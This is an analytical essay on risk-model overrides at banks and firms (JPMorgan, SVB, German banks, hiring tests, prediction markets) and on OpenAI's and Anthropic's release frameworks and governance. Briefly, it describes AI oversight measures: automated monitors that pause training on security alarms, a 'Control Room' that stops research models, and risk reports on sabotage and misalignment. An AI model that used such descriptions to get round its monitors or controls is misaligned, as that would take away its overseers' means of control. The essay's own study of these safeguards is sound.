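Hagan next looked for a way to lower the figures without changing the model. The bank used one model to calculate the capital it needed for the more complex positions and another for the simpler ones, and he proposed assigning each position to whichever group made the total capital requirement smallest. Colleagues helped him do this but warned him not to write e-mails about it. The bank eventually let him choose the initial split, on condition that each trade then stayed in its assigned group. In the recorded phone calls, Hagan sounds more like a mathematician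 annoyed by arbitrary rules than a schemer. He complained to Weiland about "creating risks when there were no risks".

Between January and April 2012 the office breached its risk limits and advisories more than 330 times. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that managers largely ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit. The bank's regulator received routine notices of the breaches and of the new model, but apparently did not ask about either. The evidence is unusually good because the e-mails and recorded calls date from before anyone knew the final loss. Less is available from the traders themselves, since several former London employees declined to be interviewed.

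### Silicon Valley Bank's deposits

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. It measured this risk by estimating how a sudden change in rates would affect its economic value of equity, which is the present value of its assets minus that of its liabilities.

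The estimate depends heavily on duration, which is roughly the percentage by which something loses value when interest rates rise by one point. A rise in rates hurts a bank's bonds, but it also reduces the present value of what the bank owes, provided depositors leave their money in low-interest accounts for a long time. If *A* and *L* are the values of assets and liabilities, and *D* is duration:

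change in equity ≈ −(D_A × A − D_L × L) × change in interest rate

Suppose a bank has assets of 100 with a duration of 4, and deposits of 92 with a duration of 2. A one-point rise in interest rates takes 4 off the value of the assets and 1.84 off the deposits, so the bank's equity falls from 8 to 5.84, a loss of 27%. If the bank's analysts then decide that the deposits have a duration of 3.5, the same rise takes 3.22 off the deposits, and the estimated loss shrinks to about 10% even though the bank has sold no bonds.

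SVB made a change of this kind in April 2022, after its measure had been over the limit on and off since 2017. It lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits following a study by a consultant and its own staff, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its 2023 review of the bank's failure. The Federal Reserve judged the change poorly supported. The deposits had grown too recently to provide much history, and rising rates give depositors a reason to move their money sooner. The new assumption brought the measure back under the limit, but it went over again as rates kept rising and customers moved money out of accounts that paid no interest.

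SVB had altered the model that was right about the danger, but its managers were less critical of another model, which they liked and relied on. This model estimated the effect of interest rates on the next year's interest income, and for years it had predicted that the bank would earn more if rates rose. In March 2022 the managers began removing the hedges that protected this income against rising rates, partly because they worried that rates would soon fall. In November supervisors told the bank that its income was falling while the model had predicted an increase. SVB had little chance of finding this out sooner because it did no back-testing, which means comparing a model's past predictions with what happened.

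The board was poorly placed to notice. Its statement of acceptable risk included only the income measure. Its risk committee heard about the breaches of the other limit, but the Federal Reserve found no evidence that managers had told the full board. The managers' pay did not encourage them to raise the subject either. It depended on short-term earnings and share returns and included no measure of risk, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of the same review.

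SVB treated its liquidity stress test in much the same way. From July 2022, regulations required the bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of withdrawals in its own test, and at the end of August it was about $18 billion short. In October, managers changed their assumptions about undrawn loans and payments during the day, which lowered the requirement by roughly $8 billion and $5 billion respectively. They had also begun to borrow more in response to the shortfall. The Federal Reserve could not establish what managers intended by the changes, but objected that both made the test more lenient at a time of severe shortfalls. Its own supervisors had known about the changes, however, and planned to examine them in 2023.

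On 8 March 2023 SVB announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and the bank expected to lose another $100 billion on 10 March, when regulators closed it. Finding the missing $18 billion would not have saved SVB from withdrawals this large. The bank might have survived if it had acted on the interest-rate measure a year or two earlier, because keeping the hedges or buying shorter-term bonds would have reduced the losses that frightened depositors. Bloomberg Law found that SVB's annual report, published two weeks before the collapse, omitted this measure, which the bank had disclosed for a decade.

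The Federal Reserve's review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure criticised both the bank's managers and the Fed's own supervisors, although the Fed had a reason to blame only the managers. The *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023), by the Fed's inspector general, also faulted both groups and put the estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund at about $16.1 billion.

### Understated defaults at German banks

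Two failures can't show how common such behaviour is. *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) examines individual loans from across the German banking system. From 2007, German banks could choose to base the capital they held against a loan on their own risk estimates or on a traditional approach that didn't use them. Banks adopted the model-based approach in stages, so the researchers could compare loans made under different rules.

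Behn and colleagues found that banks systematically underreported risk. An earlier version of their paper put the gap between predicted and actual default rates at 0.5 to 1 percentage point, which is large relative to typical default rates because most companies repay their loans. A typical company loan has two and a half years to run and an expected loss of 45% if the borrower defaults. For such a loan, the international formula requires capital of about 9.2% of the loan if the chance of default is 2%, and about 7.4% if it is 1%. A bank that reports 1% when the true figure is 2% therefore needs €18,000 less capital for every €1 million it lends. One borrower's outcome can't reveal the error, because at least 98 in 100 are expected to repay at either rate.

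Honest mistakes could produce a similar gap, since German banks began using these models just before the financial crisis, which forecasters of every kind underestimated. But such mistakes don't explain why underreporting was worse at banks that had more to gain from it. An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* has evidence that is even more awkward for the banks, which charged higher interest on loans made under the model-based approach even though they reported lower risk on them. Their lending staff apparently knew about risk that was missing from the figures the banks gave the regulator. The law required banks to use the same estimates in their business as in their capital calculations, which should have prevented this.

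A bank can underestimate risk without anyone falsifying a number. Whoever builds a credit model must choose which years of data to include, how to group borrowers and how much caution to add. If the bank prefers the lower result whenever two choices are defensible, its estimates will be too low even though it can justify each choice. The loan records can show the total effect of these choices, but not who made them or whether they realised that effect.

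### Whether a strong risk manager helps

If risk models tend to produce the results a business wants, one remedy is to give more power to the people responsible for them. Ellul and Yerramilli tested whether banks that do this take less risk. They built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies, which are the parent companies of banks. A bank scored higher if, for example, its chief risk officer's pay was closer to the chief executive's, or its board risk committee met often.

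In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli compared the banks' scores in 2006 with their results in the crisis. High-scoring banks had a smaller share of bad loans and less exposure to extreme losses. The published version, from 2013, extended the comparison to 1995–2010. A bank with a higher score in one year tended to have a lower risk of extreme losses in the next, and a higher return on assets. The return matters because a risk manager who blocked everything would have lowered it.

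The obvious difficulty is reverse causation. A bank may appoint a powerful risk officer because it is already cautious, in which case the officer isn't the reason it takes less risk. The bias could also run the other way, if banks that plan to take more risk strengthen their controls first. Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) therefore compared each bank with itself over time, which removes any lasting differences between banks, and also checked statistically for the influence of past risk on present controls. These steps help, but they can't rule out other changes within a bank, such as a new chief executive who sells the riskiest assets and promotes the risk officer in the same year.

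They also considered whether banks appoint risk managers without giving them real power, which would be the kind of decoupling Meyer and Rowan described. US law has since required large banks to have a chief risk officer who reports directly to the chief executive and the board's risk committee, but a law can't easily make them listen. JPMorgan's chief risk officer told investigators that he had not known the size or nature of the London portfolio before the press reports of April 2012. SVB had a financial risk group, but the Federal Reserve found that the group collaborated with the business more than it challenged it.

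A later study of US banks, *Risk governance*, found that those whose boards adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept performed better. Banks adopted these practices under pressure from regulators, but they could still differ in how seriously they took them. SVB's board had a statement of how much risk the bank would accept, but left out the limit that the bank was breaching.

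### Overruling a hiring test

Whether an override helps depends on what the manager knows that isn't in the model. Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied this question at 15 firms that had introduced a computerised test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test put each applicant in a high, middle or low group. Managers, whose main duty was to fill vacancies, saw the result and were encouraged to use it, but they could still hire whomever they liked.

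The jobs had high turnover, so the researchers mainly judged hires by how long they stayed. NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring* reports that testing increased the average stay by about 15%. An earlier draft of *Discretion in Hiring* explains that the firms introduced the test gradually across 131 locations, so the researchers could compare locations that had the test with those that did not yet.

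In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) counted exceptions, cases in which a manager hired somebody from a lower-scoring group while a higher-scoring applicant was available. Among managers with similar applicants to choose from, those who appeared to overrule the test more often made worse hires on average. If managers had made exceptions only when they noticed something the test missed, those who made more exceptions should have done at least as well as the rest. Hoffman and colleagues therefore conclude that managers often overruled the test because they were biased or mistaken.

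It is essential to compare similar groups of applicants, because a manager in a town with few good candidates would have to hire more people with low scores, who would leave sooner, even if the manager followed the test perfectly. The records also show hires and not offers, so some of the high scorers who seem to have been passed over may have turned the job down. The researchers also examined whether managers were sensibly accepting shorter service in return for more productive workers, and found no sign of this in the output data they had.

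The result counts heavily against letting managers overrule the test whenever they think they know better. The laboratory experiments on overruling a model suggested the same. But the result does not show that managers should never overrule the test, because one exception in five may have been excellent and the others may have cancelled out the benefit. A firm that wanted to keep the good exceptions could ask for a written reason each time and see which reasons predicted success.

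### Adjusting sales forecasts

Company forecasters have a better record than the hiring managers. In many manufacturing and retail businesses, software produces a first forecast of demand for each product and a planner then adjusts it, usually to allow for something the software has no data on, such as a promotion. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) compared more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies with actual sales. In three of the four, the adjustments improved accuracy on average.

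Large adjustments tended to improve forecasts more, while small ones often made them worse. A plausible reason is that planners need real news to cut a forecast by half, but may cut it by 3% on a hunch or just to have done something. Fildes and colleagues report that raising a forecast was much less likely to improve it than lowering it was, and that upward adjustments were more often in the wrong direction. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that planners made far better use of bad news about demand than of good news.

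Fildes and colleagues call this optimism, but some of it may have been caution. If an empty shelf costs the company more than a full warehouse, a planner may deliberately raise the forecast. The forecast is then part prediction and part safety margin, and nobody can tell how much of each. Risk estimates have the same problem when engineers add a safety margin and managers, suspecting this, subtract one. Recording the best estimate separately from the margin would let both sides debate each on its own.

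These results suggest treating overrides of a risk model differently in release decisions according to their size and direction. A large override made for a specific reason, such as a new component that the model doesn't include, resembles the adjustments that worked, while a slight reduction that happens to bring the estimate under the limit resembles those that did harm. Optimism leads managers to lower risk estimates, whereas it leads planners to raise sales forecasts.

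### Forecasts nobody had to use

Some companies have paid for good forecasts without connecting them to any decision. In a prediction market, employees trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, such as a product launching by June. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 70 cents, the traders collectively think the event is about 70% likely. An employee who knows the project is late can profit by selling, so the price can reveal information that would otherwise not reach senior managers.

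Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2015), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed producer of basic materials, which Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) had identified in a draft as Koch Industries. Although the markets had few traders and small prizes, and some employees had an interest in the outcome, the markets beat the companies' own expert forecasters, reducing the average squared error by as much as 25%. Because the errors are squared, a 25% reduction means the typical error was about 13% smaller.

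The most noticeable flaw was optimism in Google's markets. An earlier study, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2008), found that newly hired employees were more optimistic than others and that the bias grew on days when Google's share price was rising. People who sat within a few feet of each other also traded alike. This matters for any process that counts or averages people's opinions. If 100 people's errors have a correlation of 0.2, their average opinion is about as reliable as that of five people whose errors are independent. Experienced traders tended to bet against the optimism, and the markets became more accurate over time.

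The economist Alex Tabarrok praised the results of companies' prediction markets in Marginal Revolution's *Corporate Prediction Markets Work Well* (2015). Robin Hanson, an economist who has long promoted such markets, replied that it depended on what "worked" meant. According to Information Transfer Economics (2015), he pointed out that the companies had discontinued them. Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google* also describes a mixed record at Google and many other companies, even though public markets had done well at forecasting elections.

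Even an accurate price is of little use to managers who would carry on with the project anyway. The markets may also have been unwelcome, because a public price of 40 cents shows a project manager's staff that their colleagues don't believe the official date. The surviving records show more clearly that the forecasts were good than why managers didn't need them.

Tying a market to a release decision would also create a problem that ordinary forecasts don't have. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a product causes a serious accident within a year of release, and the company refunds every trade if it decides not to release. The company will hold the product back if the price reaches 5 cents. The price is 2 cents, and an engineer knows that the real risk is 20%. If she buys enough contracts to push the price to 5 cents, the company cancels the release, and she gets her money back but earns nothing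 for preventing an accident. She can profit only if she keeps the price below 5 cents and the dangerous product is released. The company could restore her incentive by sometimes ignoring the price and releasing at random, but nobody should do that with a product that might kill people. Paying directly for warnings that turn out to be well founded would be simpler.

### When the harm is too rare to count

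A bank can find out within a year or two that its risk model is wrong, but a company that releases one dangerous product a year cannot. If the company's model estimates a 1% chance of catastrophe per release and the true chance is 2%, the company would need about 1,000 releases to have a roughly 84% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard.

The lack of feedback weakens the case for trusting both the model and the managers, so a manager who distrusts the model may be right. The field studies do not show which case it weakens more. But the hiring managers made bad exceptions even though they could see their recruits leave within months, which is a bad sign for executives who may never see the results of their own exceptions.

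Companies revise their risk models often enough to count the revisions, even where disasters are too rare to count. A company could log each revision with the estimate before and after it. If revisions only corrected random errors, about half should raise the estimated risk, and the chance that at least nine of ten revisions would lower it is about 1%. Such a result would not prove manipulation, since a model that starts out deliberately cautious should become less so as data arrive, but it would justify an independent review of the reasons for the revisions. SVB's two changes and JPMorgan's new model all lowered the estimated risk.

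Companies can also collect feedback on forecasts of smaller events. Engineers can record how often they expect a valve to stick or a test to fail, and AI developers can predict a system's score on an evaluation before running it. Within a year, such forecasts would show who tends to be overconfident. Someone who predicts test scores well might still be poor at judging the chance of a catastrophe, which is a different skill. But a manager who has repeatedly been too optimistic about tests has little basis for overruling a risk model's estimate of accidents.

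The most useful lesson for release decisions is probably that the errors leaned towards optimism. German banks understated defaults, planners were too ready to raise sales forecasts, and Google's employees were too hopeful about Google. These errors did not require dishonesty, and many of the people who made them got regular feedback. A company deciding on a dangerous release would therefore have good reason to ask for more evidence when managers want to overrule a warning than when they want to overrule an all-clear.

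## Written release rules at AI companies

Several AI companies have written down in advance what they will do if tests show that a new system is dangerous. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, forbids release until its safeguards are good enough, but lets its chief executive decide when they are. Anthropic, which makes Claude, dropped a similar rule in February 2026. It now mainly promises to explain in public why it thinks the risk is worth taking.

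### OpenAI's two levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) still appeared to be in force in early December 2026. It covers only "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm and sets two levels for each.

| Ability | High | Critical |
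|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in making known weapons | Lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or makes a biological threat from start to finish without human help |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the search for serious flaws and ways to exploit them | Exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack on such targets |
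| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Fully automates AI research, for example by making a generation's progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

If a model reaches High in biology or cybersecurity, OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before customers can use it. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have such safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified them.

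OpenAI's staff first run automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have crossed a capability level. They put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, which decides whether the model has crossed the level. If it has, a Safeguards Report describes the protections and the remaining risk. The group then makes a recommendation, which the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, accepts or rejects.

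Until 2025, OpenAI judged its safeguards by rerunning its capability tests on the protected model. It dropped that method as flawed and now assesses each safeguard separately. This was probably an improvement, since a model that refuses a test question may still answer a determined attacker. But the new method doesn't produce a score that anyone can compare with a threshold, so somebody has to judge whether the argument for the safeguards is convincing.

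OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers harms as small as a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage, so an attack that killed 500 people would count under this framework but not under the older one. If the remaining risk is above "acceptable levels", OpenAI may not deploy the model without further protections. If the risk is acceptable, staff must write down why, and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail, which gives later readers a statement they can check. OpenAI does not give a probability for the acceptable level.

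### One model's path through the rules

Suppose OpenAI has trained a model that really is High in cybersecurity. A score of 60% on an automated hacking test signals that a model may have reached High, and this one would score 63% if staff tested it properly.

The framework applies only to releases that could plausibly reach a level that an existing Safeguards Report doesn't cover, and a model derived from one below High ordinarily needs no new measures. A release that the product team calls a minor update may therefore skip the test altogether. The Safety Advisory Group settles ambiguous cases, but someone has to notice the ambiguity and ask.

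A rushed test could also understate what a model can do. OpenAI aims to test a version that hardly ever refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best tools available. A team using last month's tools might get a score that is too low, such as 57%. OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on what attackers could achieve, so the group should suspect that the true figure is higher, but the framework has no rule for how many points to add.

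If the model scores 63%, staff can reinterpret the score in the Capabilities Report, which includes observations that affect its meaning. They might point out that some of the test problems were in the training data, which could be true and worth knowing. The Safety Advisory Group then makes a "holistic judgment" and may ask for more evidence, such as attacks by human experts. The framework expressly lets the group clear a model that scores below the line, but does not require the group to declare a crossing when a model scores above it. OpenAI has also used this discretion cautiously. It says it has treated models as over a level when it could not rule this out. Outsiders could judge the discretion better if OpenAI published how often it ordered further tests after scores below the line and after scores above it.

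Once the group agrees that the model is High, the decision depends on the safeguards rather than the hacking score. OpenAI chooses how to measure each safeguard and what counts as effective. If a filter stops 97% of attempts to misuse the model, an attacker who tries 20 independent approaches, each with a 3% chance of success, has about a 46% chance of getting through at least once. The group has to decide whether such a filter is good enough, with instructions to keep its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible".

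If the group recommends against release, OpenAI's leadership can overrule it and accept the remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the group, so the group cannot block a decision by delaying. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment of AI companies, urges OpenAI to remove leadership's power to overrule the group. That change alone might achieve little, because a chief executive who lost this power could appoint a more agreeable chair. Leadership appoints the group's chair and members, the members serve one-year terms, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs.

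The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. But the framework does not require leadership to consult the committee before a launch or wait for its answer. The committee could therefore learn of a rejected recommendation only after the model is on sale. The model could still be withdrawn then, but it would be too late to stop early misuse. OpenAI promises to document the group's decision and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary.

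### When a rival releases first

OpenAI may lower its own safeguards if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm "rigorously" that this has happened. It must also judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

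The idea is that attackers will use the rival's model anyway. This is the same discount for competitors that raised the decision threshold in the formula for a calculating company, and it is easy to overestimate. Suppose 100 attackers each try both companies' models, and the rival's safeguards stop 60% of them. If OpenAI's safeguards independently stop 99%, about 41 attackers get help from at least one model. If OpenAI loosens its safeguards so that they stop only 90%, the number rises to 46. Without the rival, the same change would raise it from 1 to 10. The rival's weak safeguards therefore reduce the harm from loosening by less than half. If the rival stopped only 5% of attackers, loosening would add less than one successful attacker in 100, and the argument for it would be much stronger.

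In that last case, OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival gives little security, because OpenAI could keep it by stopping 6% of attackers. Security then depends almost entirely on OpenAI's own judgement that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

Rivals can also affect an ordinary release. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group decides whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers, among other things, the risk that other companies' models already create. OpenAI is required to make a public announcement only when it formally adjusts the required safeguards. The group could therefore become more lenient because of a competitor without anyone outside the company hearing of it, though OpenAI may not have intended this.

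### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after saying it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in its coming model Astra, it announced that it was rewriting the framework. It had dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, outside organisations will take part in the revision. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* dates most of the old document to 2023. That understates the changes OpenAI made in 2025, when it redefined the abilities it tracks and dropped political persuasion from them.

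No finished replacement seems to have appeared by the beginning of December. Meanwhile, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September as the company's first Critical model. The April 2025 framework describes safeguards for High but leaves those for Critical to be specified later, so OpenAI had to set the standard for Astra outside that framework.

OpenAI has introduced other rules piecemeal, including one for training and testing reported in Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If an automated monitor flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas Thiokol's engineers were expected to prove that launching Challenger was unsafe.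 Such a rule is easier to accept for a training run, which staff can restart, than for a product launch that customers and investors are expecting.

On 18 November the company described a broader system in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). A model passes through three stages:

- In research, staff train and test it in sealed-off computing environments with no live internet access.
- In internal deployment, OpenAI's employees use it for practical work.
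- In external deployment, it becomes available to people and organisations more broadly.

A model needs a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The review before internal deployment matters because employees can give a model wide access. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post, lists access to the internet, the messaging service Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. It also describes a "Control Room" that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

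It is less clear who conducts the stage reviews. OpenAI's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the April 2025 framework the group reviews every covered deployment. The looser wording could be a real change or the style of a blog post. The status of safety cases is also unclear. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" in September. By November, OpenAI listed them among the processes it had introduced.

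### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the company's original public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause if it could not put those safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

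The third version of the policy, from 24 February 2026, replaced that promise with a list of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its competitors do and a list of what it thinks the whole industry should do. The second list includes making a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not use a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting the second list on its own. The latest version appears to be 3.4, which took effect on 8 July.

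Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) presents the change as the answer to a collective action problem. It argues that the risk that matters to society is the combined risk from all developers. If one company paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic admits that this situation has not arisen yet, but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

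The argument is coherent, and a company that expects to break a pledge under pressure does better to withdraw it openly. But the argument relies on guesses that rivals would not slow down in response to a pause and that an advanced AI company does more good than harm by staying near the front. Anthropic has a strong financial interest in believing both. The Future of Life Institute asks it to reverse the change and restore the credibility of its commitments. The timing supports the critics. A promise to pause is easy to keep while models are too weak to be dangerous, so withdrawing it as models become dangerous means it is gone just when it might have had an effect.

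Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development and release if two conditions are met. The company must have, or be about to have, a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost or that doubles the pace of AI progress, and there must be clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. The promise therefore does not apply in a close race. If every developer waited for clear evidence about its competitors before being careful, they might all put off caution indefinitely.

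In November 2026 Anthropic paused even though no written rule required it to. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company stopped general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next one by six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the delay proactive and not a response to a particular danger. Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, but he wants the industry to slow down and proposes legislation to make it do so. The voluntary pause is evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic dropped its pledge to avoid ever stopping. But outsiders could not have predicted the pause from the company's policy,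 and the policy does not prevent Anthropic from ending it early.

### Anthropic's risk reports

The main requirement that replaced the pledge is a risk report every three to six months. In each report, Anthropic must estimate the risk that remains after its safeguards, say whether it thinks its models have crossed the thresholds in its recommendations to industry, and explain why the benefits justify the risk. It must also acknowledge if it thinks a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if rivals' models are equally risky.

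The company does not publish a report with every release, but it must publish a separate analysis if it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If only its own staff use a model, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after finding that the model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of runaway AI research. The next full report must also discuss whether earlier decisions to use such models internally still seem reasonable. Few organisations review decisions that did not end in disaster, and such reviews would provide some of the evidence that accident inquiries lack.

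At Anthropic, internal experts draft each report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about the model. The policy has no procedure for resolving disagreements between them. Normally they inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its mission, only after approving the report. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that other companies create anyway, the board and the trust must both approve it, and Anthropic must publish how it compares with competitors and what it has done to encourage regulation. At OpenAI, the same argument can lead to weaker safeguards.

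| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the evaluations | Its own staff, with outside testers if it thinks a release warrants them | Its own staff, with outside testers "as appropriate" |
| Who recommends | The Safety Advisory Group | The experts who draft the risk report |
| Who decides | The chief executive or a person the chief executive names | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
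| Who can override | Leadership can reject the group's advice, and the board can reverse leadership | The board and the trust can withhold approval if the case relies heavily on rivals' risks |
| What staff must write down | Capabilities and safeguards reports, the group's reasoning, and why the remaining risk is acceptable | A risk report with the remaining danger and the benefits that justify it |
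| What the board sees | Its committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand more | The approved report and the internal criticism of it |

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as firm commitments. It met one goal almost three months early, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). That goal was to build a method of attacking its own biological-weapons filters that found at least as much as all the outsiders it pays to look for weaknesses. Another goal is to have a policy on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

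Both companies can change their rules. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group reviews changes to the Preparedness Framework, and leadership decides whether to adopt them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, compared with four in the previous two and a half years. It publishes each version with a list of changes, which is the material required for Barkett and colleagues' test for normalised deviance.

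### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Other developers' frameworks from 2025, which they may have replaced since, used similar thresholds with different consequences. Google DeepMind required a corporate governance body to find a safety case adequate before general release of a model that had reached one of its "critical capability levels". Meta said it would stop developing any model that reached its "critical" risk level, and withhold any that reached its "high" level until safeguards had reduced the risk. Unusually, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, set a numerical limit for release, requiring its models to answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of forbidden questions. Such a limit is easy to check, but it measures how often a model refuses rather than how much damage it could do.

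### Stopping a release or reviewing it

OpenAI's requirement for safeguards at High is a gate, because OpenAI may not sell the model until the safeguards are in place. The halt at Critical, the 30-minute rule for alarms and Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead are also gates. Most of the other rules only require someone to examine the risks. Extra tests, risk reports and comments from outsiders can change a decision, but a company can complete them all, learn that the danger is serious and still release the model.

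Anthropic's policy requires external review of a risk report only if the trust asks for it, or if the report both covers a model capable of automating AI research and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they may publish their disagreements. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of sending them the report but does not have to wait for the comments before acting.

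OpenAI's stage reviews may belong in either group. A model can't advance without one, but OpenAI has not published any review result that would automatically stop it from advancing. Its gate at High has a related weakness, because the people who want to launch also decide whether the safeguards are sufficient. Anthropic recommends that third parties ultimately judge arguments about whether safeguards are sufficient for all leading developers. It admits that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests would show that a model has crossed a threshold, and without that detail outside reviewers would also have to rely on judgement.

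## What AI companies did when their evaluations raised an alarm

Past releases are a better guide than written rules to what a company will do with a bad result, because the rules leave so much to judgement. Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have described several models for which their own estimates gave a warning or did not rule out a danger. They held back one of these models and limited another to selected partners. They released the rest, usually with stronger safeguards and in one case after a delay.

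### GPT-4 and the hired forecasters

Before launching GPT-4 in March 2023, OpenAI worried that the launch would intensify the race between AI developers and lower their safety standards. It hired expert forecasters to predict how the launch's timing, publicity and sales method would affect measurable signs of such a race. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the forecasters predicted that waiting another six months would reduce racing, as would quieter publicity than GPT-3's.

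OpenAI released GPT-4 without waiting the extra six months. Its *GPT-4 System Card* says that the model finished training in August 2022 and that the company had already spent six months on safety work, partly because it was worried about racing. In response to the point about publicity, the card says that quiet launches may achieve little when a model offers new abilities that are easy to use, but the same passage gives no reason for not waiting.

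The published forecast isn't enough to judge whether OpenAI should have waited, because it gives the direction of the expected effect but not its size. Suppose waiting would have cost $300 million, and racing could cause $20 billion of harm. Waiting would be worthwhile if it cut the chance of that harm by two percentage points, but not if it cut the chance by only one. OpenAI may have weighed the forecast carefully and found the delay too expensive, or it may have fixed the launch date before the forecasts arrived.

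OpenAI published a forecast that its own launch plan would make racing between AI developers worse, and no company appears to have published such a forecast alongside a release decision since. Anthropic's risk reports come closest, but they mostly give likelihoods in words. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026), for example, argues that severe, pervasive misalignment the company doesn't know about is "very unlikely". (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend.) Readers can eventually score forecasts given as percentages, but "very unlikely" is compatible with almost any outcome. OpenAI could have checked its forecasters' predictions afterwards, because they concerned measurable signs of racing, but it does not seem to have published a comparison.

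### Caution when nobody could rule the danger out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with safeguards it had designed for more dangerous models. It could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that Opus 4 could seriously help someone with basic technical training to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had not established that the model had this ability, but treated it as if it did. The safeguards, required by a stricter standard called AI Safety Level 3, included filters to block help with such weapons and better protection against theft of the model.

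OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can use websites and carry out tasks. It treated the system as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had already set out plans for stronger safeguards and more testing in June 2025, as its models approached the threshold.

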